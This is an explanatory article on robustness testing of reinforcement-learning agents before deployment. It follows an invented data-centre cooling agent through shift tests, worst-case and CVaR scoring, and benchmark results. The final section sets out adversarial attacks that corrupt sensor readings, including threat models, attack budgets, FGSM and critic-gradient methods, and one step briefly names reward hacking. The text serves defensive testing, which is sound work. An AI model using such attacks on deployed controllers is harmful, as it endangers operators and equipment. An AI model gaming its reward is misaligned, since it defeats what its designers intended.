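# Testing reinforcement-learning agents for robustness before deployment

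## Why a high average score does not show that an agent is ready

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a score for each one. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a robot arm, a server room or a folder of source code, is called the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent takes that observation into account when it chooses again.

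The state of the environment is its full condition at a given moment, and the observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. In a server room, the state includes the air temperature at every point, while the observation may be a few dozen thermometer readings. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. After each step, the agent receives a single number called the reward. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode, often with later rewards counted less.

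Training works by trial and error. The policy starts out close to random, and over many episodes a learning algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Bad early attempts are tolerable in a video game but not in a data center, so developers of physical systems often train in a simulator, a program that predicts how the environment would respond. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one that takes in weather, server load and control settings and computes the resulting temperatures and energy use. The alternative is to learn from records of past operation, without trials. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* because they judged an accurate simulator of a server room too costly to build.

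Training on records or in a simulator limits the conditions an agent encounters. Records contain only what the old controller did. A simulator can produce weather that the records lack, as Meta points out, but it can simulate only the effects that its equations include. An agent's nominal conditions are those in which it trained and in which its developers first measured its performance.

### Control policies and language-model agents

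A control policy runs a machine, a vehicle or a plant by turning sensor readings into commands for motors, valves or set points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where each action specified twelve set points and which equipment to switch on or off. The agent handed control back to the existing system whenever it had no safe action available. Field evidence of this kind is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. The economics survey does not count even Google's well-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it is.

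The same terms apply to a language-model agent, in which a language model chooses actions such as calling tools or editing files. The observation is text, such as a user's request, the contents of a web page or an error message. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. It also separates the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that executes the tool calls, stores memory and retries after errors. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a test result applies to the model and harness together and may not hold if either changes.

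### An invented cooling agent

A cooling agent that Zhan and colleagues put into a commercial data centre received about 80 values every two to five minutes. In a room with 11 cooling units, it set the fan speed and valve opening of each, 22 numbers in all. Its reward was a constant minus penalties for energy and heat. The energy penalty used the cube of the fan speed because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by 27%. The main heat penalty, for a thermometer reading T and a limit L, was proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − L)). This expression is close to zero in a cool room and 0.69 at the limit, and it rises by roughly one for each further degree.

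Now take an invented data centre, with invented numbers throughout, whose operator wants to hand the cooling of one room to a learned policy. The room has 10 cooling units and 60 thermometers in the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw their air. Every five minutes the agent receives the thermometer readings, the servers' power draw, the temperature of the incoming water and the temperature outdoors. It then sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit. An episode is one day, or 288 steps. The reward for a step is

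reward = S − 2H

where S is the energy saved in those five minutes, in kilowatt-hours, compared with what the existing controller would have used. H is the number of degrees by which readings exceed 27 °C, added up over all 60 thermometers. The existing controller, a set of conventional feedback loops that has run the room acceptably for years, is the reference policy with which the operator compares the new one.

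The operator defines failure separately from the reward. A day counts as a failure if any thermometer in a cold aisle shows more than 32 °C for three readings in a row, or if the room's automatic safety system has to take over. The reward lets the agent accept more heat to save energy, but a day that meets either failure condition is a failure no matter how much energy the agent saves.

### What the average leaves out

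Developers usually rank policies by expected return, the average that a policy π would achieve over endlessly many episodes:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step and r_T the reward after the last. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. The cooling operator sets it to 1, so every five-minute step of the day counts equally. E is the average over everything random: the starting state, the weather, the load and any randomness in the policy. In practice, testers estimate this average by taking the mean over a finite number of episodes.

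Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on an ordinary day the agent saves half a kilowatt-hour in each step, for a return of 144. On one day in a thousand, hot weather coincides with a sudden rise in load, and six thermometers read 35 °C for an hour. The penalty is 6 thermometers × 8 degrees × 12 steps × 2, or 1,152, so that day's return is −1,008. The mean over a thousand days is still 142.8. A developer who chooses by average would therefore prefer this agent to a more cautious policy that never overheats the room and has a return of 140 every day.

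A heavier penalty can make the failure show up in the average score. To choose a large enough penalty, though, the designer would need to know how often the agent fails, which is one of the things the tests are meant to measure. Raising the weight on heat from 2 to 7 puts the cautious policy just ahead, but if the bad day came once in ten thousand days, the weight would have to be about 70.

Published tests include agents that scored well on one measure and poorly on another. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on a simulated robot arm that handles a drawer. Two of the resulting policies each scored 99.6% on the task, but one stayed within its budget for joint-limit violations in 84% of episodes and the other in none. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, one learned controller cut average cooling power at the servers by 13%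 against a rule-based baseline. However, it kept temperatures in the ideal range only 64.91% of the time, compared with 76.92% for the baseline. A variant that also controlled the valves saved 10% and stayed in range 77.13% of the time. Someone comparing power alone would have chosen the first controller, despite its worse temperature control. Zhan and colleagues found a similar problem on real hardware, a small testbed with 22 servers, where two earlier learning methods used less energy but performed poorly on thermal safety.

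An average score depends on which conditions were tested and gives no information about performance under any others. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that each have an average return of 10. As conditions drift away from those of training, one agent holds steady, one declines slowly, and the third, which began with the highest returns, ends with the lowest.

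In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that had to find a goal in computer-generated mazes, a task on which such agents had reached human-level average performance. They then optimised the maze layout to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, also failed in these mazes, so swapping one agent for another with a similar training history would be a weak remedy.

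### Why small errors accumulate

An agent's mistake changes the inputs it receives afterwards, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph does not affect the next. If the cooling agent closes a valve too far, the room is warmer five minutes later. It may be warmer than in any training episode, and the agent's next choice is then less reliable. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language-model agents, where a small fabrication or a misread tool result becomes part of the input to later decisions.

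The simplest model treats errors as independent. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the probability of completing n steps without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time completes the 288 steps of a day without error on about 75% of days, and almost never completes a month without one. The model is crude. A room can recover from one bad valve setting, so an error need not be a failure, but errors also tend to cluster because one makes the next more likely.

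Evidence suggests that the performance of language-model agents can collapse abruptly rather than decline steadily. In their survey of such agents, Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long episode. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the model running out of room for text. Because the mean profit combines both kinds of run, hardly any single run earns a profit close to it.

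*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies control policies that learn only from recordings of an expert controller. It proves that when actions are continuous, like valve openings, the error in operation grows exponentially with the number of steps in some systems, even though disturbances in those systems die out by themselves. With discrete actions, like moves in chess, the error grows at most polynomially. The exponential result covers smooth policies without elaborate randomness. Sufficiently varied recordings avoid the problem, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can also avoid it.

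Zhan and colleagues trained a cooling-plant agent on recorded data alone, and it ran for 2,000 hours without a safety violation, so the worst case is not the usual one. But the theorem means that a small error on the recordings does not guarantee a small error once the policy is in control. Testers therefore have to run the policy in a closed loop, where its actions affect what it observes next, for as many steps as it will run in service.

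### Shift and attack

Conditions can depart from the nominal ones through a distribution shift or an adversarial input. A distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions that is not meant to cause harm. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen to make the agent fail. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both for an agent that lands a spaceship. Sloping ground or a change in gravity may lead the agent into risky manoeuvres and a collision, and an attacker who tampers with the sensors may make it misjudge its position or angle and fire the wrong thruster. For the cooling agent, a heat wave, a row of denser servers and an ageing thermometer are shifts, while thermometer readings rewritten by an intruder on the building's network are adversarial inputs.

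Fujimoto and colleagues count adversarial examples as a kind of distribution shift, whereas Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special kind of attack because both expose the same sensitivity to particular inputs. Shifts and attacks can expose the same weakness, but they pose different risks. For example, the cooling agent might close a valve that it should open when one particular thermometer out of the 60 is off by two degrees. Ageing affects thermometers more or less at random, so it hits that one in about one case out of 60. An attacker with a copy of the agent needs at most 60 tries to find that thermometer, and can then use it every time. A test for shifts can therefore estimate how often the agent will fail, but a test for attacks has to check whether any input within the attacker's reach will make it fail.

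Good performance in ordinary tests is weak evidence that an agent will hold up against an adversary. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes game-playing policies that did well on average against both normal and random opponents but extremely badly against opponents trained specifically to beat them, even though those opponents did not look difficult to a human.

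### The order of the tests

Validation starts with a definition of failure, which testers need in order to count failures in the later steps. They then test the agent under a broad range of conditions, search deliberately for failures, and fix the ones they find.

1. Define failure. The testers write down the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, before they see any results. For the cooling agent this is the 32 °C rule together with the safety system's takeover.
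2. Vary the conditions. They change load, weather, sensors and timing by measured amounts and record where performance gives way, including the worst-case return, the lowest average over a stated set of conditions.
3. Attack. They state a threat model, meaning what an attacker can see and change and by how much, and look for the most damaging input within it.
4. Search. An optimiser hunts for starting states and sequences of events that lead to failure without any attacker, much as Ruderman and colleagues did with mazes.
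5. Count. Search shows that a failure exists. Estimating how often it will occur in service takes a different kind of sampling.
6. Correct the reward. Some failures come from the reward itself, among them reward hacking, where the agent scores highly by behaviour that nobody wanted. People's judgements of the agent's behaviour help to repair it.
7. Retest. Retraining can alter the policy in situations that had nothing to do with the repair, so the testers repeat the earlier steps and add cases that played no part in the correction.
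8. Release in stages. The data centre in which Zhan and colleagues worked let their agent control 4 of a room's 11 cooling units at first, then 6, and only then all of them.

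## Testing the agent under changed conditions

A shift test compares an agent's performance before and after a change in conditions. The testers freeze the policy so that it no longer learns, and run it under nominal conditions. Then they change one thing about the environment, or about the signals that pass between environment and agent, and run it again. If everything else stayed the same, any difference in return or failures is the effect of the change. In a simulator, the testers can keep everything else the same by giving both runs the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Random conditions such as weather and server load are then identical until the change takes effect.

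Fujimoto and colleagues, who liken the procedure to a car crash test, introduce the shift halfway through a series of episodes and run a second, undisturbed series with the same seeds. They measure the effect as a difference of differences:

effect = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀)

The effect of a disturbance introduced midway through a simulation is (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀), where B is the mean return before the midpoint and A is the mean return after it. The subscript 1 marks the disturbed series and 0 the undisturbed one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the operator of a cooling system simulates 60 days and a heat exchanger starts to clog on day 31. The mean daily return in the disturbed series falls from 144 to 118. But the second month is also hotter, and without any clogging the return still falls from 144 to 139. The clogging therefore lowers the return by 21 a day, not 26, and by 630 over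 the month. With fixed seeds, the first halves of the two series are identical, so the formula simplifies to A₁ − A₀.

### Six places where a shift can enter

Chen and colleagues sort shifts by where they act in the loop between agent and environment. They developed this classification for RobustRLlib, a library of training methods and robustness tests released in October 2026. Here s is the state of the environment, o the observation, π the policy, a its action, r the reward and s′ the next state. In the table, a tilde on a symbol marks what the shift has altered, and "~" between symbols means "is drawn from". The cooled-room examples are invented.

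| Where the shift enters | What changes | In symbols | In the cooled room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The same action in the same state has a different result | s′ ~ P̃(s, a) | A clogged heat exchanger removes less heat |
| Observations | The policy receives altered readings | õ ~ Õ(s), then a ~ π(õ) | Thermometers drift |
| Actions | The plant does something other than what the policy commanded | ã ~ Ã(s, a) | A worn valve opens only 80% as far as it should |
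| Reward or cost | The feedback for a step is wrong | r̃ ~ R̃(s, ã, s′) | A faulty power meter overstates the savings |
| Latency | Readings or commands arrive late | õ at time t is o from time t − δ | A valve moves five minutes after the command |
| Meaning of the scene | Objects look different, or the goal moves | Several of the above at once | The operator lowers the heat limit from 27 to 25 °C |

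Dynamics shifts cover the machine's properties, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and outside forces such as pushes and wind. Observation shifts need care because noise and bias affect the agent differently. If each of the 60 thermometers is off by a new random amount every five minutes, the errors largely cancel out across sensors and over time. If a thermometer reads one degree low all day, its error shifts the agent's input in the same direction at every step. The size of the noise also has to suit the signal. An error of 0.1 is large in a signal that normally varies by 0.2 but negligible in one that varies by 100, so RobustRLlib includes a form of noise scaled to each signal's usual spread.

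Chen and colleagues add latency at three points. They delay observations by keeping a history of timestamped readings and interpolating between them, so that a delay shorter than one control step is not rounded to zero. They delay actions by holding commands in a queue and executing the one from several steps earlier. They can also make the control period irregular, so that the machine keeps carrying out an old command for longer than the policy expects.

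Shifts in the reward are a special case because they cannot change the behavior of a frozen policy, which no longer uses its reward. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupt the reward during training and test the resulting policy under nominal conditions. This test matters for a release decision mainly when the agent will keep learning after deployment, or when the operator suspects that a faulty meter corrupted the training data.

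Changes to a scene matter most for policies that work from camera images. These changes include new lighting, blur, unfamiliar background objects and a target that has moved. Rewording requests tests a language-model agent in a similar way.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) named nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including delays, incomplete observations and limits that a system must never break. The researchers built eight of these into simulated balancing and walking tasks. Two of the best algorithms of the time failed quickly when several mild disturbances were combined. However, the agents were trained and tested under the same disturbances, so the result shows how hard it was to learn in such conditions. It is weaker evidence about how a finished policy performs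 under a disturbance absent from its training.

Two later benchmarks focused on robustness. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varied masses, friction and outside forces for six simulated machines. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered more than sixty tasks and added disturbances to observations, rewards and actions. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, neither tested latency, which the 2020 suite had included.

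### Writing a test down

A description such as "we tested it with noisy sensors" is too vague for anyone to repeat the test. RobustRLlib defines a test with seven entries: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, schedule and seed. The source is one of the six places in the table, and the factor is the quantity that changes there. The magnitude is how far that quantity departs from its nominal value. The resampling rule determines whether a random value changes at every step, once per episode or not at all, and the optional schedule describes how the disturbance grows and fades.

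The mode of a test is how it changes the conditions. A stochastic test draws the change at random, while a parametric test applies a stated value, such as motors at 80% of their strength. A non-stationary test varies the change during the episode. An adversarial test computes the change from the current state to do the most harm, as in optimised attacks on observations. Several tests can also run at once, which Chen and colleagues call composition.

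Here are two tests for the cooling agent, with invented settings.

| Entry | Ageing thermometers | Load surge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Observations | Dynamics |
| Factor | Readings of the 60 cold-aisle thermometers | Heat given off by the servers |
| Mode | Stochastic | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | An offset between −1 and +1 °C for each thermometer, all values equally likely | 20% above nominal at the peak |
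| Resampling rule | New offsets every morning, constant through the day | A new starting time every day, between 10:00 and 18:00 |
| Schedule | None | Rises over 30 minutes, holds for two hours, falls over 30 minutes |
| Seed | 1 to 200, one for each simulated day | 1 to 200, one for each simulated day |

Small changes to these entries can change what each test measures. If the thermometers drew new offsets every five minutes, the first test would measure tolerance of noise, and a policy could pass it by averaging recent readings. If the surge began at 14:00 every day, the second test would no longer combine it with the warmer incoming water of the evening.

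In the thermometer test, the policy receives the altered readings, but the oracle and the return have to use the simulator's true temperatures. If the testers apply the operator's 32 °C failure rule to the altered readings, a thermometer that reads one degree low can hide a real failure, and one that reads high can produce a false one.

Testers repeat each test at several severities to find out how much change the agent can tolerate. Chen and colleagues use four levels, with Q1 closest to normal conditions and Q4 furthest from them. For a simulated hopping robot, Q1 means gravity at 0.9 or 1.1 times its normal strength, and Q4 means 0.6 or 1.4 times. The levels are specific to each factor and task, so Q3 for gravity and Q3 for motor strength are not necessarily equally severe. Some changes have no natural scale. For example, if an adversary opposes the commanded action in one test and rotates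 it in another, ranking the two by severity is a matter of convention.

The severity of a disturbance also depends on how often it occurs. Gu and colleagues disturbed the observed state of a simulated four-legged robot every 50 steps in one condition and every 100 in another, with noise of the same size. The more frequent disturbance lowered returns further. For the same reason, daily and hourly thermometer dropouts are separate tests, even if each dropout lasts equally long.

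### Choosing the ranges

How much a passed test shows depends on the size of the changes applied, and the best source for those sizes is logs from the system itself. Chen and colleagues used hardware logs from a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The logs showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, or a little over one degree. They placed both values at Q2, so Q1 is milder than the real conditions and Q3 and Q4 are harsher. A tester who stopped at Q1 would have approved the policy without testing it at the delay and noise of the real robot.

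The cooling operator can proceed in the same way, again with invented figures. Three years of logs show that server heat almost never rises by more than 20% within half an hour, so the operator sets Q2 at 20%, with Q1 at 10%, Q3 at 30% and Q4 at 40%. The thermometers are accurate to half a degree when new, according to their data sheet, but a calibration check found some a degree off after five years. The operator therefore sets Q1 at 0.5 °C, Q2 at 1 °C, Q3 at 1.5 °C and Q4 at 2 °C. The incident book also records that two summers ago a valve stuck half open for three hours during a heat wave. The operator adds a separate test that combines the stuck valve with the heat wave, which the logs and data sheet alone would not have suggested.

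Guessed or borrowed ranges can miss the conditions that matter, as happened in RRLS. For one version of the hopping robot, Zouitine and colleagues give a reference torso mass of 3.53 but test masses from 0.1 to 3.0, a range based on earlier work. Every test torso is therefore lighter than the reference, so a policy that falls over when the robot carries a load could pass all the tests.

Ranges can also be so wide that the results have little to do with any real machine. For a task in which an arm pushes an object, Chen and colleagues took their settings from an earlier robotics project. Joint damping, which resists the joints' motion, varies from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value. They sample it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the median is √(0.02 × 1,800) = 6, and in half of all episodes the joints have at least six times their normal damping. A bad score under such conditions is hard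 to interpret. Developers who choose between policies by their scores in the worst setting will also favour the policy best prepared for conditions that will never occur.

A third mistake is to set each range separately and treat all combinations as equally likely. In a cooled room, the incoming water is warmer on hot days, so testing extreme outdoor heat with unusually cold water wastes effort, and heat with warm water should get more episodes than an even grid would give it. Even when the ranges are well chosen, the simulator may respond differently from the real room.

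### Four ways to score the result

Returns from different tasks have different units. To combine them, Chen and colleagues convert the mean return R into a normalised score:

S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

On the walking and hopping tasks, R_min is the return of a policy that acts at random and R_max is that of an expert. For the cooling agent, the natural anchors are the existing controller, which by definition saves nothing, at 0 and the agent's own nominal return of 144 at 100. A return of 72 then scores 50. The invented bad day from the previous section, with a return of −1,008, scores −700, because the formula has no lower limit. The choice of anchors matters when comparing benchmarks. Zouitine and colleagues set 0 at an ordinary learning algorithm and 1 at a specialised robust one, so a score of 1 in their results is not comparable to a score of 100 in RobustRLlib.

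A normalised score is still an average. The worst-case return replaces it with the lowest mean return over a stated set of environments, and robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest such value:

max over π of [ min over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p) ]

Here p is one environment, 𝒫 is the set of environments under consideration, and J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π in environment p. The inner part finds the environment in which a given policy does worst, and the outer part chooses the policy with the highest expected return in its worst environment. If the policies are already trained, a tester evaluates the inner part for each one and compares the results.

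To make this practical, Zouitine and colleagues divide each parameter's range into equal steps and run the policy in every combination. The following grid shows the results of doing the same for the two cooling tests. Each cell gives the agent's mean daily return, then that of the more cautious policy from the previous section. All numbers are invented.

| Thermometer offset | No surge | 20% surge | 40% surge |
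|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 / 140 | 141 / 130 | 135 / 118 |
| Up to 1 °C | 142 / 135 | 137 / 124 | 126 / 110 |
| Up to 2 °C | 138 / 128 | 129 / 115 | 20 / 95 |

The agent has the higher average score over the nine cells, 123.6 to 121.7, but the cautious policy has the better worst case, 95 to 20. If the testers had changed one factor at a time, they would have obtained only the top row and the left-hand column, where the agent leads in every cell. Its weakness appears only when a large surge coincides with badly drifted thermometers.

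With ten values for each factor, a grid of three factors has 1,000 environments and a grid of six has a million, so testers use coarse steps and may miss settings in between where the agent does badly. The grid can also make the agent's worst result look worse than it is. Each cell's score is estimated from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below that cell's true value. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the worst cell with new seeds before drawing conclusions from it.

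Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst few per cent of episodes, and it lies between the mean and the worst case. Gu and colleagues list it among the possible measures of robustness, though they mostly report ordinary returns. For the agent with one bad day in a thousand, the mean was 142.8. The worst 1% consists of the bad day and nine ordinary ones, which average (9 × 144 − 1,008) / 10 = 28.8. The cautious policy earns 140 by either measure. At 5% the agent's CVaR rises to 121, so testers should fix the percentage before they see the results. They also need enough episodes, because a sample of 200 days has an 82% chance of containing no bad day, in which case CVaR is 144.

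These measures don't help if the return leaves out what the operator fears, so the fourth measure is the share of episodes that stay within a safety budget, a cap on the total harm in one episode. The cooling operator might allow a daily total of 50 degrees above the 27 °C limit, summed over all thermometers and readings. The invented bad day totals 576, which is far over that budget. The share of days within the budget should be reported separately alongside the return, because combining the two would let energy savings offset overheating.

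### Training on varied conditions

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare an agent for such tests. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws new physical parameters from fixed ranges, and the policy learns to work across them. For the cooling agent, these might be the efficiency of the heat exchangers, the heat capacity of the room and the delay of the valves. In the notation above, the method maximises the average of J(π, p) over the environments in 𝒫, not the minimum. The resulting policy can therefore perform very poorly in a rare environment if this slightly improves its results in common ones.

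Zouitine and colleagues measured this difference on five simulated robots, varying three parameters of each robot at once. They trained every method for five million steps with ten different seeds. On their scale, domain randomisation scored 1.68 on average return, while a method that optimises for the worst case scored 1.0. On worst-case return, domain randomisation scored only 0.52 against 1.0. Another method, which trains the agent against an opponent that pushes it, did better than ordinary training in the worst case (0.33) but worse on average (−0.30). The best choice of method can therefore depend on which measure is used. However, scores varied widely between seeds. For the robot that has to stand up from the floor, the leading method's worst-case score was 1.0 with a standard deviation of 3.32, which is too large to rank the methods on that task.

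Randomisation also changes what counts as a shift. If the agent trained with valve delays of up to ten minutes, a test with a five-minute delay only checks its nominal performance. The test has to go outside the training range, as Chen and colleagues' tests of a humanoid robot did. In training, they varied ground friction between 0.2 and 1.1, limb mass between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal, and action delay between 20 and 60 milliseconds. In testing, they used a friction of 0.1, a mass of 1.5 times normal and a delay of 80 milliseconds.

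Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot, either during both training and testing or during testing only. The performance of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when PPO had trained without noise. Noise during training does not always reduce performance, and one safety-oriented algorithm did better with it than without it.

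### What the largest comparison found

RobustRLlib's evaluation covers 273 perturbation configurations, each a complete specification of the kind shown above. Of these, 220 change one factor at a time at the four severity levels, in walking, handling objects, navigating a maze and driving. Another 44 compare modes of disturbance on the hopping robot, and the remaining 9 include the combined shifts. In the main set, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones. They trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per seed in every condition.

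The robust methods scored higher at every level, but both groups' scores fell from Q1 to Q4, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Robust training therefore gave the smallest benefit under the most severe changes, when an operator would need it most. Even the 10.3-point lead overstates the benefit, because the comparison pools all methods in each group and some robust methods build on a stronger basic algorithm. Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their own basic algorithm where a matching one existed. Averaged over all severities, the gain was then 5.5 to 6.6 points for methods that learn by trial in the simulator. It was smaller for most methods that learn from records, and for two of the three families the range of uncertainty included zero. One family that learns from records by generating possible futures scored 9.8 points above the standard group but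 only 2.5 above its own basic algorithm.

The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict which disturbances it would withstand. Domain randomisation that varied only physical properties during training did best against changed dynamics, as expected, but also against delayed execution. A method designed for corrupted observations did best against both those and disturbed actions. An operator concerned about delays therefore cannot simply choose a method designed for them.

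Combined shifts lowered scores the most. Chen and colleagues exposed the strongest method that learns by trial and the strongest that learns from records to several shifts at once, and both dropped below half of their nominal score. In the pushing task, this is unsurprising because the ranges for damping and mass were extreme. The result for the hopping robot is more troubling because its ranges were moderate: mass within 20% of normal, motor strength within 16%, reduced or near-normal friction, an occasional push, a little motor noise and a delay of one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). The delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, since a robot that balances on one leg falls if its corrections come late. A data-centre room changes over minutes, so a delay of 16 milliseconds would not matter there, but the room has its own critical delay, which the operator has to find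 by testing.

The most harmful shift depends on the task and on the range of changes tested. Changed dynamics did the most harm in both of RobustRLlib's combined scenarios. In *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where simulated robot hands play the piano, disturbed actions and a wrong starting hand position did the most harm, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less. Fingers have to hit narrow keys at exact moments, so errors in position matter more than the weight of the hand. Each team also chose how large to make its changes, so neither ranking carries over to another system.

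The visible or measured size of a change is also a poor predictor of how much it will reduce an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues compared eight factors for the battery-inserting robot, which works from three cameras and a written instruction. The policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. That blur altered the image by only 13%, whereas a change in brightness altered the same frames seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so these figures do not directly measure how often the robot got the battery into the mouse.

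Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of result in *RobustVLA*. They observed that slight changes in lighting or a little camera noise can disproportionately change the actions of such policies. Their upper bound on the lost return depends on the size of the disturbance, ε, only through the product λε, where λ is a bound on how steeply the policy's output changes with its input. A small disturbance in a direction to which the policy is very sensitive can therefore reduce the return more than a large one in a direction that does not affect its output. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, as errors accumulate. The cooling agent's testers therefore cannot rank their sixty thermometers by the size of the likely error. They have to disturb the readings, singly and in groups, and observe how the valves respond.

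The two drawer-opening policies that tied at 99.6% success show most clearly why safety needs to be measured separately. Chen and colleagues tested them under fourteen conditions outside the training ranges, altering friction, mass, damping, motor control and delay. They ran 128 episodes per condition for each of three training seeds. An episode succeeded if the drawer opened by more than 30 centimetres. The safety budget limited how much strain against the joint limits could accumulate in an episode. One policy, trained with domain randomisation only to open drawers, exceeded the safety budget in every episode. The other was trained under a budget, with an extra penalty wherever simulations with different physics disagreed about what would happen next, and it still exceeded the safety budget in about one episode in six.

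## Corrupting what the agent observes

An intruder who can rewrite the cooling agent's thermometer readings will choose the errors that do the most harm. To simulate this attack, testers replace the random draw in the ageing-thermometer test with an optimiser that searches for the most damaging false readings within set limits. The return and the failure rule still use the true temperatures.

Most of the places where a shift can enter are also open to attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists the policy itself as a target. Most published attacks alter the observations, according to *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025).

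### The threat model

A threat model for corrupted readings also has to specify which sensors the attacker can reach and how often. Here are two invented attackers for the cooled room.

| | Intruder on the building's network | Visitor with a heat source |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Every reading, and a copy of the policy | Only the room |
| Can change | All 60 thermometers | The six thermometers in one aisle |
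| By how much | Up to 1 °C each, in either direction | Up to 5 °C, upwards only |
| How often | Every five minutes | Once a day, for an hour |

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, one who has the policy's network and can compute with it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, says that in practice this requires access to the agent's perception system, knowledge of how its developers trained it, and the ability to alter observations in real time while running demanding calculations. Few intruders have all three. The assumption is still useful for testing, because testers already have the network, and an agent that withstands every change within the limits also withstands an attacker who knows less.

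The permitted size of the change is the attack budget, written ε. The most common rule lets each reading move by at most ε:

|õᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

where o is the true observation and õ the false one. Another rule caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of its squares. The same number then means something quite different. If all 60 thermometers are off by half a degree, the attack stays within a budget of 0.5 per reading, but its Euclidean length is 3.9.

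Research on images used small budgets so that people would not notice the changes. People don't check the 60 thermometers by eye, so the cooling operator should base the budget on what the monitoring software would detect. For example, if an alarm compares neighbouring thermometers, an attacker can change the readings more without triggering it by shifting a whole aisle's readings together than by shifting a single reading.

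Some attackers need no access to the agent's sensors. Wang and Liu studied one who rearranges the scene before the episode starts. In a simulated kitchen, this attacker may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, and a budget limits the number of such changes. Every altered scene must be one that could arise in normal play.

### One gradient step

Suppose a simplified controller reads four sensors and either opens or closes a valve. The numbers are invented, and one unit on each sensor is the usual spread of its readings. The controller's network gives each action a value, and the value for opening is 0.2 higher than the value for closing. The gradient of this difference, or how much it changes per unit increase in each reading, is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

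To shrink the lead, the attacker lowers the first, third and fourth readings and raises the second. If each moves by ε, the lead becomes

0.2 − (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)·ε = 0.2 − 1.1·ε

which reaches zero at ε = 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18. Any larger budget reverses the choice. An attacker who controls only the first sensor needs a change of 0.4, and one who controls only the fourth needs a change of 2, so the list of sensors in the threat model matters as much as the budget.

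Random errors have far less effect than chosen ones. If every reading is off by 0.19 in a random direction, only one of the 16 possible combinations of directions reverses the choice. When n sensors matter equally, the total effect of chosen errors grows in proportion to n, but random errors partly cancel, so their total effect typically grows in proportion to √n. With 60 thermometers, random errors would have to be nearly eight times as large as chosen ones to have the same typical effect.

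The attack in this example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(π, o))

L is a loss that rises as the policy's choice gets worse, here the negative of the lead. ∇ₒ L is the gradient of L with respect to the readings, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each reading, so that each one moves by the full ε. The cooling agent sets valves and fans continuously, so it has no second-best action from which to calculate a lead, and an attacker would need a different loss. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic, a second network that estimates the return from each action. The method traces the critic's gradient back through the policy to the readings to find the direction in which the policy's action loses the most expected return.

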